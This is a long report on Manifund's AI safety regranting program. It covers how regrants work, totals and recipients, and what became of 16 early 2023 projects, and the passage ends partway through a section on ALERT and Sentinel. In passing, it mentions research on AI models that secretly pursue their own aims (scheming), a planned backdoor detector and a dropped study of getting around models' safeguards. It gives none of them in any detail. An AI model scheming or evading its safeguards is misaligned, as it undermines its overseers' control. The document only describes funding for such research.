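# AI safety projects funded by Manifund regrants and what became of them

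## How regrants work and what counts as an outcome

Manifund is an American charity whose website lets anyone seek funding for a public-benefit project. Many of these projects are in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023, Manifund has also given budgets to outside experts, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to support. A grant from one of these budgets is called a regrant. By July 2026, regrantors had made 331 regrants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Most went to AI safety, but small sums went to other projects, such as an experiment on reducing the need for sleep.

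The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The fund gave away about $100 million in six months. Manifund announced its own version with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor.

### A grant from start to finish

In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech wanted to update his survey of who was working on what in AI safety. Like most applicants, he posted a proposal on Manifund's site, asking for $8,000 for a basic version and up to $17,000 for a fuller one. On the form, applicants describe the project's goals, how they would use the money, the team's track record, the most likely ways the project could fail, and any other recent funding. They also set a minimum sum and a deadline, and Manifund pays only if offers reach the minimum by the deadline.

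Regrantors don't have to wait for someone to post a proposal. They can approach someone they know and, under Manifund's *Process for selecting grantees*, write the proposal for them, which ordinary donors cannot do.

Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, soon gave Leech $9,000 between them. Other donors gave $12,000 through the site, bringing the Manifund total to $21,000. Manifund's pages label such totals "raised overall", though they leave out money a project gets elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), gave a further $5,000 after one of its staff heard of the proposal through a Manifund post. Money from funders outside Manifund is follow-on funding. The survey came out in December 2024. A glossy edition for policy people never appeared, and Leech kept the spare money for the 2025 survey. These details come from *Reviewing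 AI safety regranting*, an assessment by Richardson, a Manifund employee. By 2026 Manifund was telling donors that an $8,000 regrant had led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest", but by Richardson's figures Coefficient Giving paid $5,000 of the $26,000 total, less than a fifth.

A regrantor usually explains the decision in a public comment on the project page. Nanda, for example, wrote that a blogging fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". Manifund then checks that the grant is legal, serves the public and fits the charity's mission. It can veto the grant but expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time. Regrantors may sometimes support projects they advise, under a stricter review, but generally may not pay their own salaries. Manifund publishes the names, sums and reasons, so projects too sensitive for publication have to seek funding elsewhere.

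Money can reach a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant, but it does not always get there. Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* lists a $2,500 grant to a forecasting website that its recipient had not yet claimed.

Grantees have light obligations after they are paid. Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for Seer, a software library to which Nanda gave $719 in 2026, sets out the standard terms. The recipient needs written consent for any substantive change to the project and must return unspent money. The recipient has to submit progress reports and a final report only "upon the Charity's request", and the grant runs until the recipient marks the project complete. Some grantees post updates anyway, and some write a closing report on what they did with the money.

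### Regrantors and the donors behind them

Most regrantors have jobs in or near AI safety and make grants on the side. The 2025 group included Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research, and Becker, then at the evaluation group METR. Several had received regrants in earlier years. Manifund's chief executive, Austin Chen, also has a budget. Budgets have run from $50,000 to $400,000 by Richardson's account, but Nanda's grants in the 2025 cycle add up to about $450,000, so the upper figure cannot be a firm limit.

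Regranting is fast for donors because one person can approve a grant without a meeting. It also lets donors benefit from what regrantors happen to know. Becker, for example, knew that Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask anyone for support, and gave $7,200 to pay for five weeks of his time. Regrantors can also make grants too small for a large foundation to bother with, such as for a plane ticket or a few months' living costs. Many recipients have no registered charity behind them, so most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that normally pay only established charities) can't give to them directly. Manifund acts as the charity and handles the agreements and transfers.

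This is largely Manifund's own sales pitch, and Becker's experience supports only part of it. He had expected his wide professional network to be his advantage, but only one of the eight grants he listed came from asking that network for recommendations. Another, Long's, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He was happier with another part of his strategy, looking for projects that other funders found too small or too politically awkward.

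### Where recipients turn next

Regrants seldom last long, and recipients who want to continue usually apply to one of three larger funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 forum post. Its grant to the research nonprofit Redwood Research was $36 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is about seven times what all regrantors together had spent by July 2026.

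The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, planned to give $20–40 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes many small grants to individuals, so its applicants are most like the regrantors'. Its committee members score each application, and the fund approves those with a high enough average.

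All three work mainly from applications, so a grantee who applies can point to the reasons regrantors published for funding them. Manifund thinks these comments helped Timaeus, a research group that got its first research funding from regrantors, raise more from SFF.

### Five classes of outcome

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Grew | The project, or an organization that came out of it, later had more staff, a larger budget or substantial follow-on funding. |
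| Delivered | The promised product, or a close substitute, exists and outsiders can examine it. A paper, dataset, tool, course or event would qualify. |
| Changed course | The work done differs in its aim or main product from the work in the proposal. |
| Stopped | Someone involved has stated that the work ended short of its aim, or the organization has closed. |
| No public trace | A search finds no report, no product and no later activity that belongs to the project. |

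A project that finishes what it promised and then ends counts as delivered, not stopped. The classes also overlap. In a later proposal, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four studies and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the results. The group never built the planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), and it dropped a study of one way to get around models' safeguards. It did not publish the main product of a third study, though some of the ideas went into a paper funded by the British government's AI Security Institute. The fourth study led to a position paper. Meanwhile, Timaeus itself grew and merged into a larger organization, Resolution. The project therefore changed course and delivered in part, while the group running it grew, mostly with money from other sources.

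### What later money and missing reports can prove

Follow-on funding is the easiest outcome to count. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, gathers many of these later grants from public sources, although some funders keep theirs private. In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund treated the growth of a grantee's funding as the return on the original regrant. A later grant is useful evidence that informed people found the project promising, but it doesn't show that the research was right or that anybody used it. The second funder's judgment also isn't independent of the first's if it rests partly on the regrantor's public endorsement. Nor does a lack of later grants mean a project failed, since a small team can finish a useful dataset and need no more money.

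The field also has more money now. Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, both depend heavily on AI. A project from 2023 that raised far more in 2026 did so when funding was much easier to get, and any competent group in the field would probably have seen some of the same growth.

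A missing report proves even less. Recipients owe one only if Manifund asks, and some regrantors do not want the paperwork. One grantee praised a funder named Marcus, apparently the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, for requiring no "reporting theater". Timaeus posted its closing report more than a year after the funded work had stopped, and the group was expanding in the meantime. A missing report is some evidence when there is also nothing on the grantee's own website or in the places where the product should have appeared, but it supports "no public trace" rather than "stopped". A closing report can overstate success, because whoever writes it has an interest in making the work look good.

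The hardest claim to support is about what would have happened to the project without the regrant. Supporting it requires, at least, evidence about which other funders were willing to pay at the time and what the grantee would have done while waiting for them. Suppose a regrantor pays for a year's work, and there was an 80 percent chance that someone else would have paid for it three months later. Then there is an 80 percent chance that the regrant only let the work start three months earlier, and a 20 percent chance that the project would not have happened without it. Starting earlier may be valuable, but much less so than the whole project. A full accounting would also include what the other funder did with the money it saved and what the regrantor could have supported instead.

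Grantees can describe what they would have done without a regrant, and the proposal form's question about other funding provides a record from before anyone knew the result. Direct evidence of what happens when a regrantor declines a project is rare. Becker passed over several projects that excited him because he thought better-informed grantmakers could judge them with little effort, and all of them got funded. His money would have changed little for those projects, but they are weak evidence about regrants in general because he singled them out for that reason.

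### Funder chicken

A project can go unfunded even when several funders like it. *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, a 2014 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. A donor who learns that the other will pay does best to give the charity nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

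To illustrate the problem, suppose Alice and Bob have $40,000 each. They both admire a project that needs $40,000, and each also has a private favorite that needs the same amount and that the other cares nothing about. The shared project is worth 10 points to each of them, and a private favorite is worth 6 points to its backer.

- If Alice pays for the shared project, Bob is free to fund his favorite. She gets 10 points and he gets 16.
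- If both hold out and fund their favorites, each gets 6 and the shared project gets nothing.
- If they split the shared project and each put the remaining $20,000 into half of a favorite, each gets 13.

Alice would rather pay than see the shared project fail, because she gets 10 if she pays and 6 if it fails. But she would much prefer that Bob pay, and Bob has the same preferences. This is why the situation is compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. GiveWell's solution was to split the cost, with both sides being honest about their plans.

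Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from August 2023, reported "a bit of" this behavior among its own regrantors within weeks of the launch. Public pledges do not prevent it, because they also show regrantors when someone else is about to pay. The minimum sum helps somewhat, because a regrantor who pledges first pays nothing unless others pledge enough to reach it. One regrantor offered to add 10 percent to whatever others gave to a project, and a colleague took up the offer. Becker sometimes made small early grants to signal interest and prompt others to act.

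Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* uses almost the same name for a different problem, in which foundations refuse to commit until someone else has approved the group. A new group then can't get money without a track record, which it needs money to build. An early regrant can give the group enough to start, and there is a fairly strong case that it made a difference if every other funder really was waiting for someone to go first. In a standoff like Alice and Bob's, each funder is ready to pay if the other won't. A regrantor who pays first in that situation may save the project some months of waiting, but paying first is weak evidence that the project needed that particular grant.

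## What the grant records show

In July 2026, Manifund's public dashboard listed 331 regrants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. They totaled $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project. The averages differ because many projects received several grants. For example, Manifund's *Joel Becker* page lists five separate payments of between $650 and $10,000 from Becker to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

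Neither average describes a typical project, because a few very large grants raise both. In 2023 the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $400,000, in two equal parts, for computing power and other costs of research on aligning language models, according to Manifund's review of that year. That sum equals 64 grants of typical 2025 size.

The same review counts $2.01 million in grants for 2023, of which $95,000 came from private donors, so regrantors gave about $1.9 million. They gave another $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. That leaves roughly $1.2 million for 2024 and the first months of 2025.

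The July totals should be nearly complete for these three rounds. Manifund was still raising money for the next round when it published *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026). Regrantors have made at least three grants since July, two by Nanda and one by Hobbhahn, but these add only $25,400.

### A few projects took most of the money

In the 2025 cycle, regrantors made 146 grants to 88 projects. Manifund rounds most of the amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, and they add up to about $1.98 million. The eight largest projects were:

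| Project | From regrantors | Raised overall |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue | $135,000 | $238,000 |
| Apart Research, which brings newcomers into safety research | $115,000 | $135,000 |
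| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | $98,000 |
| Research on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate reason about each other's choices | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The eight projects that received the most from regrantors got $1.11 million, or 56 percent of the money, though they were only 9 percent of the 88 projects. The mean across all projects was about $22,500, and the median was about $7,000. Without the top eight, the mean falls to about $11,000.

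Individual grants were just as uneven in size. The median was about $6,250. Fifty-four grants were under $5,000, and together they cost about $92,000, less than the film. Ten grants of $50,000 or more totaled $845,000. When Manifund (2025) announced the cycle, it described regrants as small, fast grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 fell in that range, and the six above it accounted for a third of the money.

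Much of this reflects how individual regrantors work. Nanda and Becker together gave about $800,000, or 40 percent of the total, in 33 grants. Kidd and Chen made 68 grants, nearly half of the total number, with about 15 percent of the money. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund named at the start of the cycle have no grants on the list.

How successful the program looks can therefore depend on whether one counts dollars or projects. If the eight largest projects had all succeeded and the other 80 had all failed, most of the money would still have gone to successful projects.

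### What kinds of recipients got it

Manifund does not sort its grants by type of recipient. The breakdown below puts each of the 88 projects in the first category that fits:

1. **Outside AI safety:** the main aim is something else, such as animal welfare, organ donation or prediction markets.
2. **Advocacy and media:** the work is for the public, journalists or policymakers. This includes programs that train writers.
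3. **Training:** the money helps people learn, change careers or meet others in the field. This includes local groups and conference travel.
4. **Established organizations:** the recipient does research or builds tools and had already raised at least $1 million, which is Manifund's own line for a group that is no longer small.
5. **Young organizations:** the recipient does similar work but had raised less.
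6. **Individual researchers:** the recipient is one person or an informal team.

| Type | Projects | Regrants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established organizations | 3 | $540,000 | 27% |
| Individual researchers | 28 | $389,000 | 20% |
| Advocacy and media | 12 | $360,000 | 18% |
| Young organizations | 7 | $287,000 | 15% |
| Training | 20 | $267,000 | 13% |
| Outside AI safety | 17 | $87,000 | 4% |
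| Unclear | 1 | $50,000 | 3% |

The unclear case is a project titled simply "Philanthropic advising". Some other placements are debatable too. AI Digest counts as media because it makes explainers, but Becker, its largest backer, valued it as a way to test AI systems in realistic conditions. Moving AI Digest to young organizations would raise their share to 19 percent and cut the share for advocacy and media to 13 percent.

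The boundary between young and established organizations is the least certain, because the dashboard doesn't show how much a group had raised before. Forethought received two thirds of the money in the established row. Some well-funded groups, such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, are in other rows because the rule sorts by purpose first, so the share that went to established organizations of every kind is higher than 27 percent.

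That is a surprisingly large share for a program meant to find projects that bigger funders miss. Manifund had told regrantors that Coefficient Giving and others should already know about a group with more than $1 million behind it, and that it was less excited about such grants. It allowed for cases where a large funder knows about a group but can't support it, for example because of reputational risk.

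Two regrantors, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Hobbhahn gave it $25,000, but he thought institutions should be paying for its conference venue and noted that this was not the kind of grant he had planned to make. The case for Forethought rested more on the quality of its work than on its need for funding, though the regrantor Alexandra Bates also thought it was somewhat short of money.

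Projects outside AI safety made up almost a fifth of the list but received 4 percent of the money. Most of these grants came from Chen and were for $5,000 or less.

The 2023 money went more heavily to technical work. Manifund's review counts $1.57 million of the $2.06 million that projects received that year as technical AI safety, $112,000 as AI governance, and $97,000 as biosecurity. These labels overlap, and the totals include private donations and money from a separate scheme in which investors buy shares in charitable projects, so the figures don't exactly match the categories above.

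### Why the amounts for one grant differ

Manifund has published several totals for some of its best-known grants. The totals differ mainly because regrantors added money later and because some include private donations.

Manifund announced $112,000 for Timaeus in August 2023. Regrantors then gave more, and Richardson puts the final sum from four regrantors at $143,200. The "raised overall" figure is $144,650, so private donors presumably gave the other $1,450. Manifund's review of 2023 lists the grant at $100,000, which is only the share from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who contributed first.

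Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) also uses the larger total. It says that Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from SFF. The remaining $144,700 matches the "raised overall" figure.

Apollo Research appears with totals of $310,000, $335,000 and about $339,000. The payments in Manifund's ledger for the project can be added up to reach all three:

- Payments of $200,000, $100,000 and $9,999 make $309,999, which Manifund announced as $310,000.
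- Later payments of $15,000 and $10,000 bring the sum to $334,999. This matches the $335,000 in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).
- Smaller payments of $4,000, $250 and $160 bring it to $339,409, the total raised overall.

The ledger entries do not list the payers, so this is a reconstruction. Manifund's *Marcus Abramovitch* page confirms one part of it, a grant of exactly $9,999 to Apollo. The dates fit less well. Manifund says that regrantors gave the $335,000 between August and December 2023, but the payments add up to that total only if they include the $10,000 payment, which Apollo received about a year later.

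Richardson lists $37,000 for ChinaTalk, and Manifund's 2026 appeal lists $38,000. The difference is probably rounding, since a true figure of about $37,500 would explain both.

Mixing regrants with donations matters more when the donations are large. Lightcone's page shows $238,000, but $103,000 did not come from regrantors. In 2023 the independent researcher Joseph Bloom received $25,000 from Abramovitch and the same amount from a private donor, Dylan Mavrides. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund mentions only the regrant and says it enabled six months of research, although Mavrides deserves as much credit. The regranted amount is the right figure for judging a regrantor's choices, but the total a project raised, including from funders outside Manifund, is better for judging what it achieved with the money.

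Regrantors' own pages can also mislead, because they list very small gifts alongside large grants. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists nine gifts of $50 or $100 from 2024, to groups such as the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in the same column as a $55,000 grant for independent research. The dashboard's list for 2025 includes two $50 grants by another regrantor, Nuño Sempere. If the dashboard also counts Nanda's small gifts, they make up nearly 3 percent of the 331 grants and almost none of the money.

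### What the records leave out

The dashboard has no field for outcomes, which is its largest gap. Manifund promises to publish only what is already known about a grant on the day a regrantor makes it. A project that finished early and one that never began look the same on the list.

Grantees' updates fill only part of the gap. Some post progress on the project page, as David Moss did for a study of how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism. Others report privately. Bloom sent monthly updates to Abramovitch and Mavrides, which outsiders know about mainly because Abramovitch mentioned them in a comment.

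The totals also don't show how much money recipients have received. At the end of 2023, Manifund counted $2.06 million as sent to projects, but users had withdrawn only $1.62 million from the site. Some of the difference was probably due to timing, since several regrantors spent much of their budgets in the last weeks of the year.

The dashboard's list of grants is also slightly incomplete. For the cycle, it omits $1,500 for a 2025 workshop on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), which appears on Nanda's page, and $5,000 for a study of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety content, which appears on Abramovitch's. Omissions of this size hardly affect the totals, but a regrantor may have made a small grant that the dashboard doesn't list.

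Manifund also handles large sums outside the regranting budgets. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes two investments and a loan that Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety funder AISTOF arranged through the site. They total $1.15 million, more than half of what regrantors gave in the 2025 cycle, and none is on that cycle's list. The $5.1 million covers only the regranting program, so it understates how much money Manifund handles for AI safety.

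The dashboard covers only grants that regrantors made, so it doesn't list the proposals they turned down. People posted 150 proposals through Manifund's open call in 2023, and many of these proposals got nothing from a regrantor. Finding out what happened to those applicants would be one of the better ways to estimate what regrants changed, particularly where a regrantor seriously considered a proposal and narrowly turned it down.

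## What became of every AI safety grant in two early groups

This section follows every AI safety grant in two groups from 2023, which are small enough to trace in full and old enough that most of the results should be in. Manifund's 2026 appeal to donors picked out only the regrants that had turned out best, so it can't be used to estimate how often regrants work.

The first group is the AI safety regrants that Manifund announced in the program's first month. The earliest announcement, Austin Chen's *Manifund: what we're funding (week 1)* (2023), reported about $70,000 in six large grants but named only one, a literature review. The next announcement listed 12 projects. Their amounts add up to $606,500, which fits Manifund's stated total of "$600k+", so that list is probably complete. Four of the 12 are unrelated to AI safety, such as a startup that hoped to prevent cavities with engineered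 bacteria, and a fifth, "Alignment is Hard", had only private donors. That leaves seven projects, or eight with the literature review. Up to five grants from the first week are missing, and some of those may have been for AI safety.

The second group is the eight grants, totaling $51,000, that Becker listed from his first budget. Becker dated them to 2022, but the program began in July 2023. Two are only loosely about AI. ALERT prepared for catastrophes of every kind, and The Base Rate Times was a forecasting website. This section still covers them because dropping them would mean choosing which of Becker's grants to follow.

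No project is in both groups, so there are 16 in all. The table gives the regrants as Manifund or Becker first listed them, with the amount requested in brackets where known. Several projects later raised more. "Unsettled" marks projects that fit none of the five outcome classes, usually because the last news of them was an interim report.

| Project | Regrant (sum asked) | Promised | What came of it | The people since | Class |
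|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First announcements** | | | | | |
| Apollo Research | $310,000 | Research on testing and understanding AI models | Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims | Grew from 8 to about 40 staff | Grew, delivered |
| Timaeus | $112,000 | Six-month trial of a new way to study how models develop in training | Papers and a lasting research group | Merged into Resolution | Grew, delivered |
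| Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner | $60,000 | Paper on measuring (dis)empowerment | Literature review and draft definitions; paper still in preparation at last report | Raised money to move to Montreal for AI safety work | Unsettled |
| Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple | $30,000 ($244,000) | Experiment linking brain scans to language models | Not begun by early 2024 | Thiergart joined the SL5 Task Force | Unsettled |
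| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Research on trajectory models and agent simulators | SAE Lens, a widely used interpretability library | Leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute | Changed course |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | $10,530 ($10,530) | Literature review | An outline of the review, and work on a different paper | Doctoral student at Oxford | Changed course, stopped |
| Apart Research's hackathons | $5,000 | Five international hackathons | Apart continued and expanded | Apart raised $135,000 through Manifund in the 2025 cycle | Grew |
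| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | An AI safety game | Open platform for interpretability research | Johnny Lin still works on it | Grew, changed course |
| **Becker's first budget** | | | | | |
| ChinaTalk | $17,550 | Coverage of China and AI | Newsletter and podcast with early reporting on DeepSeek | Went from part-time to five full-time staff | Grew, delivered |
| Greg Sadler's Good Ancestors | $10,000 | Running an advocacy group | The group continued | Sadler was still there in 2026 | Delivered |
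| ALERT | $8,000 | Team to spot and respond to catastrophes | Forecasting team and weekly brief | Nuño Sempere runs its successor, Sentinel, with a cofounder | Grew, delivered, changed course |
| Robert Long | $7,200 ($12,000) | Strategy document and research on AI consciousness | Paper on AI systems' reports about themselves | Founded Eleos AI | Delivered |
| Holly Elmore | $2,500 | Organizing for a pause in frontier AI | Campaigning that became PauseAI US | Founded PauseAI US | Grew |
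| The Base Rate Times | $2,500 | Forecasting website | Recipient had not claimed the grant when Becker listed it | Unknown | Unsettled |
| Zhonghao He | $1,750 | Paper linking neuroscience and interpretability | The paper | Researcher on how AI affects human thinking | Delivered |
| Alexa Pan | $1,500 | Explainer on China's internet emergency center | Nothing public | Unknown | No public trace |

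### How the outcomes add up

Seven of the 16 projects grew and seven delivered. Four did both, so ten did at least one. Four projects changed course, one stopped, one left no public trace and three are unsettled.

Some of these projects could reasonably be classified differently. Long's counts as delivered rather than as having grown because it's unclear whether Eleos AI came out of the five weeks that regrantors and donors paid for. If it did, eight projects grew. Good Ancestors counts as delivered because Becker's grant was for running costs and the group kept running. In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, listed Sadler as an author affiliated with Good Ancestors.

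Projects that changed course often turned out well. Bloom and Neuronpedia both abandoned their first plans and built tools that other researchers use. Lin eventually closed Neuronpedia's funding page because the platform had changed so much that the old request no longer described it.

The results look better weighted by dollars than counted by project. Apollo and Timaeus received $422,000 of the roughly $606,000 in the table, or 70 percent. The five projects with no finished product (Thiergart and Dalrymple's, Fornasiere and Greiner's, Farrugia-Roberts's, Pan's and The Base Rate Times) received about $104,500, or 17 percent, and more than half of that went to Fornasiere and Greiner.

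These two groups are probably better than average. Their 16 projects include six of the seven on Manifund's 2026 list of its best regrants, even though they date from Manifund's first months and it has funded about 200 projects since it started. Regrantors may have found the most obvious gaps first, and projects from 2023 have had the longest time to succeed.

Farrugia-Roberts, Thiergart, Fornasiere and Greiner all went on to other safety work although their projects failed. The later work of Pan and of Marcel van Diemen, the founder of The Base Rate Times, is unknown here. This is weak evidence for betting on people, as some regrantors say they do, because most of these people had already chosen careers in AI safety. Farrugia-Roberts, for example, had a research job before the funded weeks and another lined up for afterwards.

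ACX Grants, a program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks all its grantees for updates and prints a note beside those who send none. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has such a note for six of its first 24 projects. Manifund's system of optional updates doesn't flag missing ones in this way. The notes don't show why a grantee sent no update, though, and many ACX grantees said the request had gone to their spam folders.

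### A brain-scanning experiment that was too expensive to start

Thiergart and Dalrymple wanted to know whether a simple mathematical mapping could connect human brain activity to a language model's internal activity. Thiergart had helped show that researchers can steer a model's output by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity while it runs. Other work had found that a linear mapping can translate between the internal representations of two models. They guessed that some aspects of a human brain state could be translated in the same way.

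They planned to scan the brains of about 25 volunteers in an MRI machine for an hour each, then train a mapping between the recordings of their brain activity and a language model. If it worked, developers might be able to steer a model toward a particular person's state of mind, so that it represented that person's opinions better. Developers might also train reward models, which score other models' answers during training, to reproduce what happens in a human brain when somebody makes a judgment. Dalrymple and Thiergart hoped that these scores would be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledged that the most obvious risk was that AI systems may not make value judgments the way humans do.

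Their Manifund proposal budgeted $244,000. Scanner time was only $16,500, and most of the rest was pay and taxes for one researcher and one engineer. Abramovitch gave $15,000 and Hubinger matched it. Abramovitch didn't feel able to judge the science and called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". The two grants were meant to get the work started until other funders had given enough for at least a smaller version of the project.

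The other funders didn't contribute. In early 2024 Abramovitch asked Thiergart for news and reported that work had not started, because the project still lacked the minimum funding it needed to be viable. The $30,000 was in Thiergart's account. The pair expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the money.

Manifund's minimum-sum rule is supposed to keep money from sitting unused like this. But the minimum here must have been far below what the experiment needed, or Manifund would not have paid out $30,000. The money went unused for at least half a year, though the grant may have done little harm if Thiergart then returned the money or found another use for it.

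By 2025 Thiergart was at the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, and Manifund had given her a regranting budget of her own.

### Two research grants with missing papers

Hubinger's $60,000 grant to Fornasiere and Greiner paid for six months of work on a paper about empowerment and disempowerment. They wanted definitions precise enough to use in mathematics and in practice. One step was to treat agency as a matter of degree and work out what increases or reduces it.

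According to their update on Manifund, they spent three periods in London working with Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and joined a larger research group on causality and incentives. They reviewed research on empowerment in information theory, AI and community psychology. They also compared several definitions of empowerment and related them to harm, benefit and control. At the time of the update, they were preparing a submission to a major machine learning conference.

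That is a good account of how they spent the money, but outsiders can't examine a paper in preparation, so the grant doesn't count as delivered. Fornasiere and Greiner received another $10,000 through Manifund about a year after the first grant, to move to Montreal and work on AI safety full time.

Farrugia-Roberts's project is easier to judge because he evaluated it himself. The stated goal of his *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory* was to review the literature on a mathematical theory of how neural networks and similar models learn. AI safety researchers had recently become interested in the theory but had little introductory material. He had already surveyed the literature for a master's thesis, so six weeks looked like enough time to write the review.

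Adam Gleave, the regrantor, paid the full $10,530. He disclosed that he had supervised Farrugia-Roberts during an internship in 2021. He was unsure whether the theory would be useful and noted that fashionable theories of deep learning "rarely pan out", but he thought a good introduction would save many people time if they were going to study the theory regardless.

Farrugia-Roberts recruited some co-authors and sketched the review, but wrote little of it. He called the project a failure. The six weeks still produced two other things:

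- He replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The replication became the basis of a joint paper, "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning".
- He learned to run experiments on specialized Google chips that researchers could use for free, and gave other alignment researchers a tutorial on it.

Farrugia-Roberts had wanted to fill a gap between two jobs and do something useful for alignment in the meantime. He told Gleave this, but Gleave was most excited about the review and made it the focus of the public proposal he wrote. The project therefore failed by the proposal's standard, though it did fairly well by Farrugia-Roberts's own. Since regrantors can write proposals for the people they fund, the same thing could happen to other grantees, and an outcome class based on the public proposal will sometimes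 be too harsh.

In the meantime, other researchers published three papers that partly met the need for an introduction. Farrugia-Roberts planned to finish the review in late 2024. In 2026 he reported on Manifund that he was guiding the development of introductory material on the theory with Iliad, an organization for mathematical research on AI alignment. If that material comes out, beginners will have roughly what Gleave paid for, about three years late.

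Lucy Farnik's project also faced a problem that was harder than it looked. She wanted to find the goals hidden inside AI models, and asked for between $500 and $38,000. She isn't in the table because Manifund's August 2023 announcement listed her project among those still looking for money, and it's unclear whether a regrantor later funded it. All the funding she received went toward her salary.

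Farnik reported that interpreting goals "turned out to be out of reach". Her funders had agreed to a proposal that allowed for this, so she moved on to easier questions that might eventually lead back to the hard one. She first studied how models represent grammar, and then how they pass intermediate results from one layer to the next. For this she used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. She did the later work under Nanda at MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

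### Robert Long and Eleos AI

Long studies AI consciousness and whether AI systems might have interests that people ought to take into account. Becker, who had briefly shared a house with him in early 2023, learned that Long had experiments in mind that required access to the most advanced models but was unsure whether to ask the AI companies for it. Becker found this absurd and thought Long should be asking the bigger question of whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

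In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long promised a strategy document for the field and more time on experiments. Becker based the grant on the time Long was spending on interviews, articles and searching for jobs and funding, which was a bit less than half his time, or about 20 hours a week. That made 100 hours over five weeks, which Becker rounded up to 120 and paid at $60 an hour, for a grant of $7,200. Other donors brought the total to $12,020.

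Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch". It had let him finish a paper with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, on whether an AI system's reports about itself could be evidence of its moral status. This grew into a small research program, which included a 2024 paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Long's report doesn't mention the strategy document. He withdrew $10,000 of the grant, and the other $2,020 was still in his Manifund account more than two years later.

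About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. By Manifund's account it has raised more than $2 million, and it carried out the first welfare evaluation officially commissioned by an AI company, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eleos had three people in November 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

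Manifund presents all this as the result of a $7,200 regrant. The regrant probably deserves some credit for the paper. Becker's notes from the time suggest that it deserves less for the rest:

- Becker didn't think that Long needed the money "in some sense".
- Long and Perez were already writing their paper when Becker made the grant.
- Becker expected to affect only part of Long's working time, and only for five weeks.
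- Long was already one of the leading experts on the subject and had just published a major report on it.

Becker's advice may have mattered more than the $7,200. He had been pushing Long toward experiments since early 2023, and his public comment on the grant mentioned the idea of starting a research group. But in his report, Long credits the grant with the paper and the work that followed from it, not with the decision to found Eleos. Given his reputation, Long could quite possibly have founded it anyway.

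### From ALERT to Sentinel

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech first planned ALERT as a prestigious and expensive team to respond to global emergencies, but the team never formed. Nuño Sempere's *History and origins of the Sentinel project* describes how he took up a cheaper version. Sempere and his colleague Misha Yagudin had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made around $19,000 on prediction markets but couldn't do much to help people get out. Sempere wanted one team to spot such events early and another to act on the warning.

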